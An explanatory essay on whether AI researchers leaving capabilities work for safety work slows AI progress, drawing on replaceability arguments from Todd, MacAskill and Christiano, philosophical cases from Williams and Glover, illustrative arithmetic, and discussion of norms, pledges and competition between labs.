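# Does moving AI researchers from capabilities work to safety work slow AI progress?

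## The question and the terms it needs

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems employ many people to make those systems more capable and far fewer to keep them from causing serious harm. People who worry about the dangers of AI often hope that researchers will move from the first kind of work to the second, because safety research needs more people. Some also expect AI to advance more slowly as a result, but others who share the worry disagree.

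Take a researcher who trains large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, at one of these companies. She plans training runs, works out why some of them fail and looks for ways to get a better model out of the same computing power. A safety team has offered her a job and she is inclined to accept. For her move to slow AI progress, most or all of the following would have to be true:

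- Her employer cannot quickly find someone who does her old job equally well, or can do so only by taking that person from other work on more capable AI.
- AI systems cannot take over the tasks she leaves behind.
- The speed of progress depends on how much work people like her do, and not only on computing power and data.
- Rival companies do not make up for what her employer loses.
- Her new work does not strengthen AI systems by as much as her old work did.

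A clear failure of any one of these could cancel most of the effect.

### Capabilities work, safety work and frontier labs

Capabilities work is research and engineering mainly meant to make AI systems able to do more. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by the AI company Anthropic, gives the examples of making language models more efficient and improving algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results.

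Some of this work affects the pace of the field much more than the rest. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked experts whether people who want to reduce the risks of AI should take jobs that advance it, and eleven replied. In *Anonymous advice*, one of them singled out work that makes it more efficient to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, and did not include most academic machine learning. 80,000 Hours gives a similar ranking in the August 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), where training ever larger models on more data probably speeds the field up most, and fine-tuning finished models and building applications does less. That ranking may be out of date, but by either account the researcher in the example does the kind of work whose loss would affect the pace most.

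Safety work is research and engineering whose main aim is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Anthropic distinguishes alignment capabilities, the search for training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, from alignment science, the study of whether those methods have really worked. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. RLHF also made models more commercially valuable, and safety researchers have often argued over whether it was safety research. Anthropic believes it was. Defining safety work by its main aim leaves open its capability spillover, which is how much of the work also makes AI more capable, more useful or quicker to build. One of the experts who wrote to 80,000 Hours found the boundary between safety and capabilities work too fuzzy to guide most decisions,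 since interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) can plausibly advance both.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, but the list changes as companies catch up or fall behind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover companies well behind the leaders, so the looser definition better suits a question about the leading edge.

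### What a replacement changes

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would have happened otherwise. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, illustrated the idea in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and so seems to have saved 100 lives. If this surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore less than 100 lives. Counterfactual impact can also be negative. The essay *Replaceability* describes a surgeon who saves 3,600 people over a career in which the replacement would have saved 4,000, so 400 fewer people are saved because this surgeon took the job.

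Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Todd wrote the 2015 piece to correct some people's belief that the surgeon example showed replaceability to be nearly total, so that taking a job makes almost no difference, whether the work is harmful or useful. He apologised for having presented the idea too simply. The example shows only that counterfactual impact is smaller than it looks, and the remaining impact can still be large. Todd gave several reasons why turning down a job may make a difference. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. The person who got the offer was probably the best candidate, so the next one will do the job less well. Whoever takes the job also gives up another one, and leaving that work has its own effects.

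That last point complicates the AI case, because labs hire from one another. Suppose the researcher's lab replaces her with someone from a rival who does 90% as much work as she did. The rival then hires a physicist who does 70% as much as she did and who would otherwise have stayed in physics. Her old lab has lost 10% of her work and the rival has lost the equivalent of 20%, so the industry has lost 30%, which is the difference between her output and the physicist's. The net loss per departure is the capability labour the whole industry loses when one person leaves, after hiring has adjusted, averaged over many such cases and measured in units of that person's work. It would be one if nobody filled her place, and zero if a newcomer to the industry who was her equal did.

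Todd also held that causing harm is still wrong when someone else would have caused it anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them. Whether a researcher should do dangerous work that others would do anyway is the same kind of moral question, and a researcher could decide to leave on those grounds while expecting no effect on the pace of AI.

### Where the researcher goes

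When a researcher leaves capabilities work, it matters where she goes next. The smallest move is a transfer to a safety team in the same lab. Capabilities work loses her hours but not her knowledge, because former colleagues can still ask her why a training run went wrong. Her managers can also ask for her back. Safety work gains someone with access to the strongest models. 80,000 Hours also lists more computing power and stronger collaborators as advantages of such a post. In a May 2026 interview for *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Todd added that people inside a lab are well placed to see a safety method through to its use in the product.

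If she joins a safety team at a rival lab, her old employer also loses her knowledge, and a competitor gains it. She may have to keep specifics secret, but she brings her sense of what works to a lab where capabilities teams work nearby. Across the industry, the head count is the same as for a transfer, with one fewer person in capabilities and one more in safety. That may change, since 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction roles try out for other roles instead.

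Outside institutes include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and university groups. A researcher who moves to one of these takes her labour and knowledge out of the frontier labs, although the labs can still read anything she publishes. In her safety work, she will usually have less computing power and less access to unreleased models than she would inside a lab, but she will be freer to criticise the labs in public.

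She could also leave AI altogether and write software for a bank. Capabilities work would lose as much as if she had joined an outside institute, but safety work would gain nothing. This case is useful mainly as a comparison, because any slowing that follows must come from her departure alone. There are also intermediate cases, such as a job at a company that builds medical products with AI but does not try to advance the frontier.

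A simple headcount favors the three moves into safety work but overstates their benefit. Todd roughly estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people worked full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, while 100,000 to a million worked on AI capabilities, depending on where one draws the line. One person is then at least 0.05% of the safety group and at most 0.001% of the capabilities group. But the capabilities group includes many people with little influence on frontier models, so these shares understate the loss to capabilities work when a researcher who trains those models leaves. If she had turned the safety job down, the team might also have hired the next candidate, so her counterfactual contribution to safety is less than that of one full researcher.

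### What would count as slower

A lab that loses good people may fall behind its rivals while AI as a whole advances as fast as before. The lab's investors would call that a slowdown, but someone worried about the technology might not. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that when one developer drops out of the race, those who stay in it continue to pose the risks that the dropout wanted to avoid. *How to think about slowing AI*, an essay for an online debate about pausing AI, goes further, arguing that a lone slowdown by a leading, safety-conscious lab is bad because it delays dangerous AI only slightly and leaves less careful companies to build the systems that matter most.

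A setback at one lab may also slow the others a little, because labs learn from each other's publications, products and leaks. But labs compete for computing power, staff and investment, as 80,000 Hours notes, so a setback at one may also help the others by freeing some of these resources.

Most of the dispute about departing researchers concerns a broader delay to the whole frontier, in which the best model anywhere reaches a given level of ability in March, say, instead of January. Public campaigns to slow AI usually aim for this kind of delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

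One can also slow progress towards dangerous systems in particular. *How to think about slowing AI* treats many kinds of AI as safe, including medical imaging, robotics and image generation. It places the danger mainly in large language models, along with some reinforcement learning and some work in biology and chemistry. If that is right, a researcher who moves from training language models to building AI that reads X-rays helps delay dangerous systems, even though she still advances AI.

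The timing of a delay also matters, so a one-month delay doesn't always give safety researchers the benefit of a full extra month. The same essay uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before anyone deploys a system that could cause an existential catastrophe, and assumes that safety research is especially valuable then. If progress slows now and partly catches up later, dangerous systems still arrive later than they would have, but crunch time is shorter. This can happen if computing power keeps accumulating while research is slow, allowing developers to move faster afterwards, which is known as a hardware overhang.

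### From a departure to a delay

The researcher's resignation would delay a future AI system in three steps. First, her lab looks for a replacement, perhaps raising pay or hiring someone from another lab, and may give some of her tasks to AI systems. Second, capability labour across the industry falls by the net loss per departure, which one can estimate from how the supply of researchers and the demand for them respond to pay. Third, progress slows by an amount that depends on how much it needs that labour. Anthropic names training data, computing power and improved algorithms as the main ingredients of better models. Researchers contribute most directly to the algorithms, and a lab can keep buying chips and collecting data after one of them leaves.

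A little arithmetic ties these steps together. Let N be the industry's total capability labour, in units of her work. Let n be the net loss per departure, and let e be the percentage by which progress slows when capability labour falls by one per cent. Her departure then slows progress by the fraction

e × n / N

To illustrate with invented numbers, if N = 5,000, n = 0.3 (as in the physicist example) and e = 0.5, one departure slows progress by 0.003%, which puts the frontier about 16 minutes behind after a year. A hundred such departures would put it a little more than a day behind. Losing one scientist who did the work of a hundred colleagues would have the same effect, if the same share of that work went unreplaced. If either n or e is zero, a departure causes no delay, however talented the person who left.

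The formula covers only missing labour, but a move can also change what other people do. An experienced researcher who moves into safety may start projects that others join. But too many newcomers in one place may be a problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company.

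When a researcher leaves capabilities work, her old colleagues may follow her. Or the most worried researchers may leave, with nobody left to object when a project looks reckless. 80,000 Hours thought an employee could help act as an organisation's "conscience", especially at a small company, but advised against taking a job mainly for that purpose.

Outsiders also notice these moves. Carlsmith conceded that a safety-minded person who joins an AI company may signal more approval than they feel, and so lend the company trust it has not earned. A public resignation could reduce trust in the company, while a quiet transfer to its own safety team might reassure people that it has the dangers under control. If the direct effect of one departure is anywhere near as small as 16 minutes a year, the reactions of regulators, investors and other researchers could easily have a larger effect, either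 slowing AI progress or speeding it up.

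## The view that labs replace the people who leave

The simplest reason to expect no delay is that the lab will hire someone else. Philosophers argued about this kind of reasoning long before frontier labs existed, usually using the example of a scientist who could work on weapons.

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the post and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young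 chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this zeal alarms him.

If the prediction about the other chemist is right, George's refusal does nothing to slow the weapons research and may speed it up. Williams devised the case as an objection to utilitarians, who judge an act by how much good it does overall. He thought they would find it obvious that George should take the job. Williams stipulated what the other chemist would do, but for AI labs the equivalent prediction, that someone else will fill the job, is the part in dispute.

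In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), Jonathan Glover considered a weapons scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no weapons research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it if he does not. A hired killer or a police torturer could make the same excuse, since someone else would be willing to take those jobs too. Few people would accept it from them, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it hard to refute. The usual reply, "what if everyone did that?", does not help much, because if everyone in the scientist's position took a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, there would be no more weapons research than before.

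Glover also separated acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

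On the invented figures used earlier, if a researcher left and nobody made up for any of the lost work, the frontier would be about 53 minutes behind after a year. That delay is tiny even without replacement, because the industry is large. Replacement can reduce it to 16 minutes, or to none.

### From one replacement to a chain

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of 80,000 Hours, turned the argument into career advice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. Such jobs attract many good applicants, so if she turned hers down, the charity would hire someone nearly as able, who might save nine. Sophie's contribution is then one life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, he saw no reason to think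 she would cause more carbon dioxide emissions than the engineer who would otherwise have had the job, and she might cause fewer.

By this reasoning, if a lab's second choice does nine tenths of a departing researcher's work, the lab loses only a tenth of it. But the second choice probably has a job already. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example, and Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already addressed this complication. He called the comparison between a worker and her immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". It leaves out what he called the "Iteration Effect", in which the replacement leaves a job that someone else must fill, that person leaves a job too, and so on.

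The earlier example of the physicist was a chain of two, and the same sum works for any length. Count the departing researcher's output as 1. Let q₁, q₂, …, qₖ be the outputs of the people who move in turn, each into the post that the person before has left. The industry loses

(1 − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂) + … + (qₖ₋₁ − qₖ) = 1 − qₖ

The middle terms cancel if people do about as much in one post as in another. The net loss then depends only on the last person hired, who comes into capabilities work from outside. If this newcomer does 95% as much as the researcher who left, the net loss is 0.05 of a researcher, however many labs hired from one another. If nobody comes in, qₖ is zero and the industry loses a whole researcher.

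That last possibility is realistic when a skill is scarce. According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a machine learning expert willing to work in government or for a small charity can probably find a post that might otherwise have stayed empty. Frontier labs can usually outbid such employers. When a researcher resigns from a lab, the chain of replacements may therefore end with an unfilled post in a government office, and the frontier would lose almost nothing. If that office tests AI systems for dangers, the vacancy would reduce safety work.

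### Christiano's sequence

In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, went through the problem in six steps, each meant to be less naive than the last. He was unsure of the later steps and hoped that people who knew more economics would improve on them.

Christiano began with the view that a person should choose the job with the best direct consequences. He then turned to the familiar reply that someone else will take the job anyway. On that reply, taking the job matters because the worker can spend the salary on good causes, while a substitute would have spent it differently. It also matters if the worker would act differently on the job, as would someone who plans to sabotage the company, an example Christiano gave.

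In the third step, one more person willing to do a job lowers its wage very slightly, and employers then buy slightly more of the work, by an amount that depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. Wages adjust slowly and unevenly, but Christiano expected the calculation to hold on average over many such decisions. His fourth step was that the supply of labour is very elastic in most industries, because people whose pay falls move to other work. One more willing worker therefore hardly changes the total amount of work done. The same should be true in reverse. When a researcher leaves capabilities work, pay there rises very slightly, and someone in another field who had nearly been tempted to switch now does.

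In the fifth step, a person who takes job X displaces someone into job Y, who displaces someone else into job Z, with small effects on wages along the way. Nobody can trace such a chain to its end, so Christiano compared the economy before and after one worker is added. If the economy uses its workers about as efficiently as it can in both cases, the extra worker adds whatever activity is most productive at the margin, whichever job they chose. Skills limit this conclusion, since a machine learning researcher cannot do a nurse's job. But people with two skills can choose which to use, and Christiano thought that even this choice has no effect if others with the same skills are undecided between the same two jobs.

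For a researcher choosing between capabilities and safety, the strongest version of the replacement argument may be that a colleague would offset her move. Suppose some of her colleagues would be happy doing either kind of work. When she moves to safety, she fills a vacancy there and leaves one in capabilities. One of those colleagues then takes the capabilities job instead of the safety one, and both teams end up the size they would have been if she had stayed.

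Christiano's sixth step adds that workers differ in their values as well as their skills. Many care about what their work does, and they weigh this against pay. Someone who turns down a higher salary for the sake of safety makes the workforce as a whole choose jobs very slightly more by values and less by pay, and this slightly changes which jobs people do. Christiano thought the analysis might not hold for someone whose values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the same jobs.

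"Slightly" here is relative to the whole workforce. In an industry of 5,000 researchers, a shift of 0.01% is half a researcher, which is a large part of the effect one person could hope to have. Christiano's conclusion is therefore compatible with a net loss per departure well above zero, though it undermines the assumption that the net loss equals the departing researcher's whole contribution.

### Why the argument might fit AI labs

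Replacement is nearly complete when far more people want a job than there are places. In a 2020 podcast by Koehler, Todd and colleagues, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd gave the example of British barristers, whose number he took to be capped. Frontier labs meet much of this condition. They pay well, their work is prestigious, and many of their posts attract a large number of applicants. If research compute limits how many researchers a lab can keep busy, its posts are capped in much the same way, and when a researcher resigns, the lab hires the next applicant.

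However, having many applicants does not guarantee a good substitute. Todd thought the best candidate for a job might well have twice the impact of the next best, even after hundreds had applied. If a few people are far better than everyone else, the gaps between candidates are widest at the top, so a bigger pool can make the best candidate harder to replace. This objection is strongest for star researchers and much weaker for the many people whose work is good but not exceptional.

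Labs may also find it easier to hire replacements for capabilities work than for safety work. In 2020 Todd said that DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had funds for more safety researchers than they could find, partly because a salary cannot make people care deeply about the problem. Capabilities work presumably depends less on that motive. If this difference persists, a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety could add most of one person's work to safety while barely slowing AI progress.

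Several labs pursue similar ideas, so even if one fails to replace a researcher, another may soon make the discovery she would have made. As a simple model, suppose five labs are looking for the same improvement in training. Each would need 20 months on average if it worked alone, and its chance of success is the same every month. The first success then comes after four months on average. If one lab gave up, the average wait would be five months. If it lost only one of its ten people working on the problem, and with that person a tenth of its monthly chance, the wait would grow by about two and a half days. A replacement who did 90% as well would cut this delay to about six hours. These figures are invented, and the model assumes that the labs search independently. If they all copy the same published idea, losing one researcher matters even less.

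This part of the case has probably become stronger over time. A commenter on *Reducing catastrophic risks*, an earlier career guide, thought that someone entering AI had a comparatively high chance of making an advance nobody else would have made, because so few people had researched the field. This is much less plausible when several large companies are working on the same problem.

Companies and countries can use the argument too. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that if the country closed down its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. *If I don't do it somebody else will* (Butterflies and Wheels) treats his remark as a typical case of the argument. In AI, the argument requires rivals to have spare capacity. A competitor that is already using all its chips and staff cannot easily take on work that another lab has dropped.

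### A strong claim and a moderate one

These arguments could support either of two conclusions. The stronger one is that a departure causes no net loss. This requires the chain to end with a newcomer who is as good as the person who left, and the work not to suffer while the lab finds and trains a replacement. That can happen, but it would be surprising if it happened every time. Even in the five-lab model, whose assumptions favor the replacement view, a departure still causes a delay of a few hours.

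In the moderate version of this view, a departure changes less than it seems to. Todd expressed this in 2020 as a "replaceability factor", the impact a person really has divided by the impact they appear to have. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives, but saves only 10 that a replacement wouldn't have, has a factor of 0.1. Depending on supply and demand, the factor could be anywhere from zero to one, and it would be near one at an employer that is growing fast and hires everyone who is good enough. When pressed for an average across jobs, Todd guessed 0.5, without data. If the same guess held for capabilities work, a departure would delay the frontier by about 26 minutes a year on the earlier figures, half the delay with no replacement.

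In 2015, writing for 80,000 Hours, Todd retreated from heavy use of the argument and named two ways people misused it. Both treated an effect that was smaller than it seemed as no effect at all. Some people ignored direct harm and took a job in a damaging part of finance, for example, because they thought someone else would do the damage anyway. Others ignored direct impact and assumed they would achieve little at a good nonprofit because it could always hire someone else.

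Among other things, he apologised that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, used the argument to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He also feared that the argument had put people off valuable work. Lila Rieber (2015) described such a case that same month in *The bittersweetness of replaceability*. Rieber had planned to save lives as an infectious disease researcher, then concluded that this would at best displace applicants who were about as good, and became deeply depressed while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful.

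Both misuses have counterparts in AI. A researcher may stay in capabilities work because she thinks a successor would do the same things, or turn down a safety job because she thinks the team will find someone else. She might do better to follow Todd's advice and ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire her. Her choice would matter more if the post would stay empty for a year than if three good candidates were waiting.

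### Harm that would happen anyway

Even if the strong claim were true, and the lab filled her post the next day with someone just as good, many people would still object to the work if they thought it dangerous. This is close to Williams's point about George, which was that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Utilitarians hold George equally responsible for whatever he fails to prevent, including the weapons that the keener chemist goes on to develop. Williams called this negative responsibility, and thought it made integrity unintelligible because it cuts people off from the convictions they act on.

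Glover named the rival idea after Solzhenitsyn, who had said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admired people who live by that principle but distrusted the principle, because they avoid doing wrong themselves while others may suffer as a result. He compared it to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel is pulling a wicked woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, her one gift to a beggar. When other sinners grab on, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

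MacAskill defended some controversial careers on similar grounds. He argued that if Sophie does no more harm in a job than her replacement would have done, and gives much of her pay to charity, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. He cited Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But MacAskill did not extend the defence to jobs such as contract killing, and he was willing to grant that George should refuse. MacAskill (2017) later argued more cautiously, in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, that choosing work that itself does serious harm is almost always a mistake, even when the good it makes possible looks larger.

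*The Moral Problem of Worse Actors* takes an intermediate position. It considers an engineer who knows that a more ambitious and amoral engineer will replace her if she leaves. On its account, staying may be permissible or even obligatory, but the work remains objectionable and she takes on further responsibilities by doing it. The same would apply to an AI researcher who stays for this reason.

None of these positions predicts how fast AI will advance. George may be right to refuse even though the weapons research goes faster without him. Likewise, evidence that departures slow AI would not show that anyone has a duty to leave, because that duty also depends on how dangerous the work is and what good it does.

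Moral views can still affect speed if enough people share them. If George refused the job, it would go to someone else only because another qualified chemist was willing to take it. Glover thought that refusing on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among other scientists, and would let the person who refused campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also described spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it, but he warned that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. Refusals would leave frontier labs short of staff only if they spread well beyond the people who already worry about AI, to the physicists and programmers who would otherwise fill the vacancies.

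## The view that departures slow capability work

People who think departures slow capabilities work take the very high salaries at frontier labs as a sign that good replacements are hard to find. An employer who could immediately hire someone just as good would have little reason to pay so much. These people also argue that if enough people refuse the work, the supply of replacements will shrink.

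### What an offer and a salary reveal

80,000 Hours finds the replacement argument fairly weak in its review of jobs at frontier AI companies. The version it was still publishing in March 2026 dates from August 2024. 80,000 Hours says that hiring rounds are an imperfect test but that, as Todd had also argued, whoever gets the offer is probably better than the next candidate. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, and that a company gets more done when a larger number of able people are willing to work for it.

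The point about offers is meant for people deciding whether to accept a job, but it applies even more strongly to people deciding whether to leave one. The researcher in the running example has spent years learning how her lab's training runs fail, knowledge that the runner-up from her hiring round lacks. That part of the gap between them closes as a newcomer learns, but the reply gives no indication of how wide it was to begin with.

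Pay and hiring speed are harder to interpret, since a company that hires fast can presumably also fill a vacancy fast. The effect of a departure depends on whether the company has a fixed number of posts or already hires everyone who is good enough and still wants more. 80,000 Hours seems to think the labs are closer to the second case, in which nobody suitable is waiting. High salaries fit that, but they would also fit a market where labs compete for a few top researchers while hundreds of people wait for ordinary posts.

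80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. That may be sensible career advice, but ignoring replacement means assuming that the industry loses all of the leaver's work. Todd's rough guess that it loses half seems a better default.

Todd's more recent remarks support the view in a general way. In an 80,000 Hours podcast about his 2026 book, he said that AI companies spend higher revenue on more chips and a bigger research workforce, which speeds up progress. By this reasoning, a smaller workforce should slow progress, but the same growth in revenue gives the labs more money to replace people who leave. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd called the risk of speeding up AI a big argument against lab jobs, and left each person to decide how much weight to give it.

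One of the experts who advised 80,000 Hours anonymously thought a single person's contribution too small to worry about. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds a six-thousandth. If one of the 6,000 left, nobody replaced her, and progress slowed in proportion, the field would be about 88 minutes behind after a year. That delay is very small, but it isn't zero, and it grows with the number of people who leave. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical work. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) makes a related complaint, that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay at all.

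### Recruiting researchers away on purpose

A plan that circulated in 2022 proposed recruiting all capabilities researchers into safety work until someone had solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One explicit goal was to slow capabilities work relative to safety work. Supporters would talk to researchers one by one and mentor newcomers who would go on to mentor others. They would also try to make safety work more prestigious than capabilities work. The plan compared capabilities research to the fossil fuel industry, which pays well but carries little prestige, and suggested that greater prestige might draw researchers to safety work from labs that safety groups could never outbid on salary.

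One critic thought the plan was hopeless at that scale. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and the field, including engineers, numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without changing their minds. The critic also saw some reason to think that returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. If so, a person's effect on a field depends on their share of it, which on Todd's estimates is far larger in safety than in capabilities. Nearly all the benefit of moving a capabilities researcher to safety would then come from the added safety work, and recruiting someone from physics would do about as much good.

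A supporter of the plan replied that a few companies and top universities made 80% of the progress, and that fewer than 1,000 people were advancing general capabilities. If the relevant field has 1,000 people, one person moving to safety removes 0.1% of the capabilities workforce, at least a hundred times the share that Todd's estimates imply. The critic agreed that far fewer people were making significant progress towards general AI, but still doubted that anyone could persuade them. The labs have hired heavily since 2022, so 1,000 is probably too low now, but each departure still slows progress more when the work is concentrated among fewer people.

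### How a norm could shrink the pool

If researchers are persuaded one at a time, others can replace them. Grace was more interested in what happens when a whole group starts to see an activity differently. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who think them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would now seem strange, although nobody negotiated this. Grace suggested that if concern about AI research became fairly widespread, participation might fall substantially, including among people who weren't concerned themselves. For example, a physicist who doesn't fear AI might still turn down a lab job that her friends would find shameful.

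An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10,000 people could do capabilities work, the industry has 5,000 jobs, and output falls evenly from the best person to the worst, who does half as much as the best. The industry hires the top 5,000. If one typical employee leaves, the 5,001st-best person takes the job, and the industry loses 14% of an average employee's output. Now suppose that a norm leads some of the 10,000 to refuse capabilities work, and that those who refuse are no better or worse at it than the rest.

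| Share of the pool that refuses | Posts left empty | Fall in total capability labour | Loss per employee who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 0 | 0.003% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0 | 14% | 0.29 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 31% | 0.52 |

Refusals to do capabilities work would slow the labs only slightly at first. If the labs had 5,000 posts and 10,000 people could do the work, a fifth of those people could refuse and the labs would still fill every post by hiring less able candidates. Going from 50% to 60% refusing would slow the labs more than the first 50% did, because posts would begin to stand empty. If 50,000 people could do the work, posts would stand empty only after nine in ten refused. The effect would be weaker if the labs raised pay or trained people from other fields, and stronger if the most able people were the most likely to refuse.

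Some evidence suggests that concern is spreading inside the labs. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one takes the stakes seriously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI in case that became necessary. But people can sign it and keep doing capabilities work, so it does not show that the pool of capabilities researchers has begun to shrink.

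Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution. Some of these are weak evidence about researchers' norms because regulators did much of the slowing, as when the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, is better evidence because the scientists themselves organised a moratorium and later drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Penicillin was delayed even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The assumption that someone else will do the work can therefore be wrong for a decade even when the work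 is extremely valuable, though it is less likely to be wrong in a field as crowded as AI.

### Whether one person can claim a share

If a norm did slow AI, the counterfactual impact of a researcher who left because of it could differ greatly from an equal share of the slowdown.

In the last row of the table, 6,000 people refuse and 1,000 posts are empty. If any one of the 6,000 had been willing, the industry would have had another worker, who would on average have done 0.86 of an average employee's work. Adding up that figure for all 6,000 gives more than 5,100 employees' work, but the industry has lost the work of fewer than 1,600, or about 0.26 per refusal. When only a few people refuse, the table puts the loss from each refusal at 0.14. The larger figures apply only to a mass refusal, which hasn't happened. Someone who refuses may still share moral responsibility for what a group does,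 as Glover's bandits did for the stolen beans, but that does not help to predict how fast AI will advance.

Her decision has a larger effect if other people leave because she did. Suppose each departure leads on average to r further departures, where r is less than one. Her decision then produces 1/(1 − r) departures in all, counting her own. That is 1.25 departures if r is 0.2, and 2 if r is 0.5. No one knows the value of r for AI researchers.

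A conditional pledge would make a researcher's choice depend on what others choose. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have each signer promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too. Signers could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. The idea came partly from synthetic biologists who voluntarily gave up work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

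One more signature might then be enough to make hundreds of people stop at once, though most signatures would have no effect. Labs would also struggle to train hundreds of replacements within a few months. But signers could lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor.

### Whether rivals would overtake

The pledge would cover every frontier lab, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, because a lab might fall behind if it were the only one to lose its staff. Scott Alexander raised this concern in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). As Grace summarises it, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so more reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing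 consensus in the industry that progress may soon need to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

Whether rivals cancel the effect of a departure depends on how far ahead of them the researcher's lab was. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B and loses researchers. The delay to the frontier is A's slip or A's lead, whichever is smaller. If A slips by one month, it still reaches the next level of capability first, one month late. If A slips by five months, B gets there first and the delay is only three months. If the researchers had left B instead, the frontier would not have been delayed unless B had been about to overtake A.

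A commenter on the pledge proposal used an index of model capabilities to estimate that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. These rough figures imply that if only the careful labs lost staff, the delay would be at most a few months, or a year on Yudkowsky's older guess.

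That limit holds only if B would keep up its pace with nobody ahead to learn from. It also leaves out the rare researcher with an idea that no other lab is trying, whose departure could delay the whole field.

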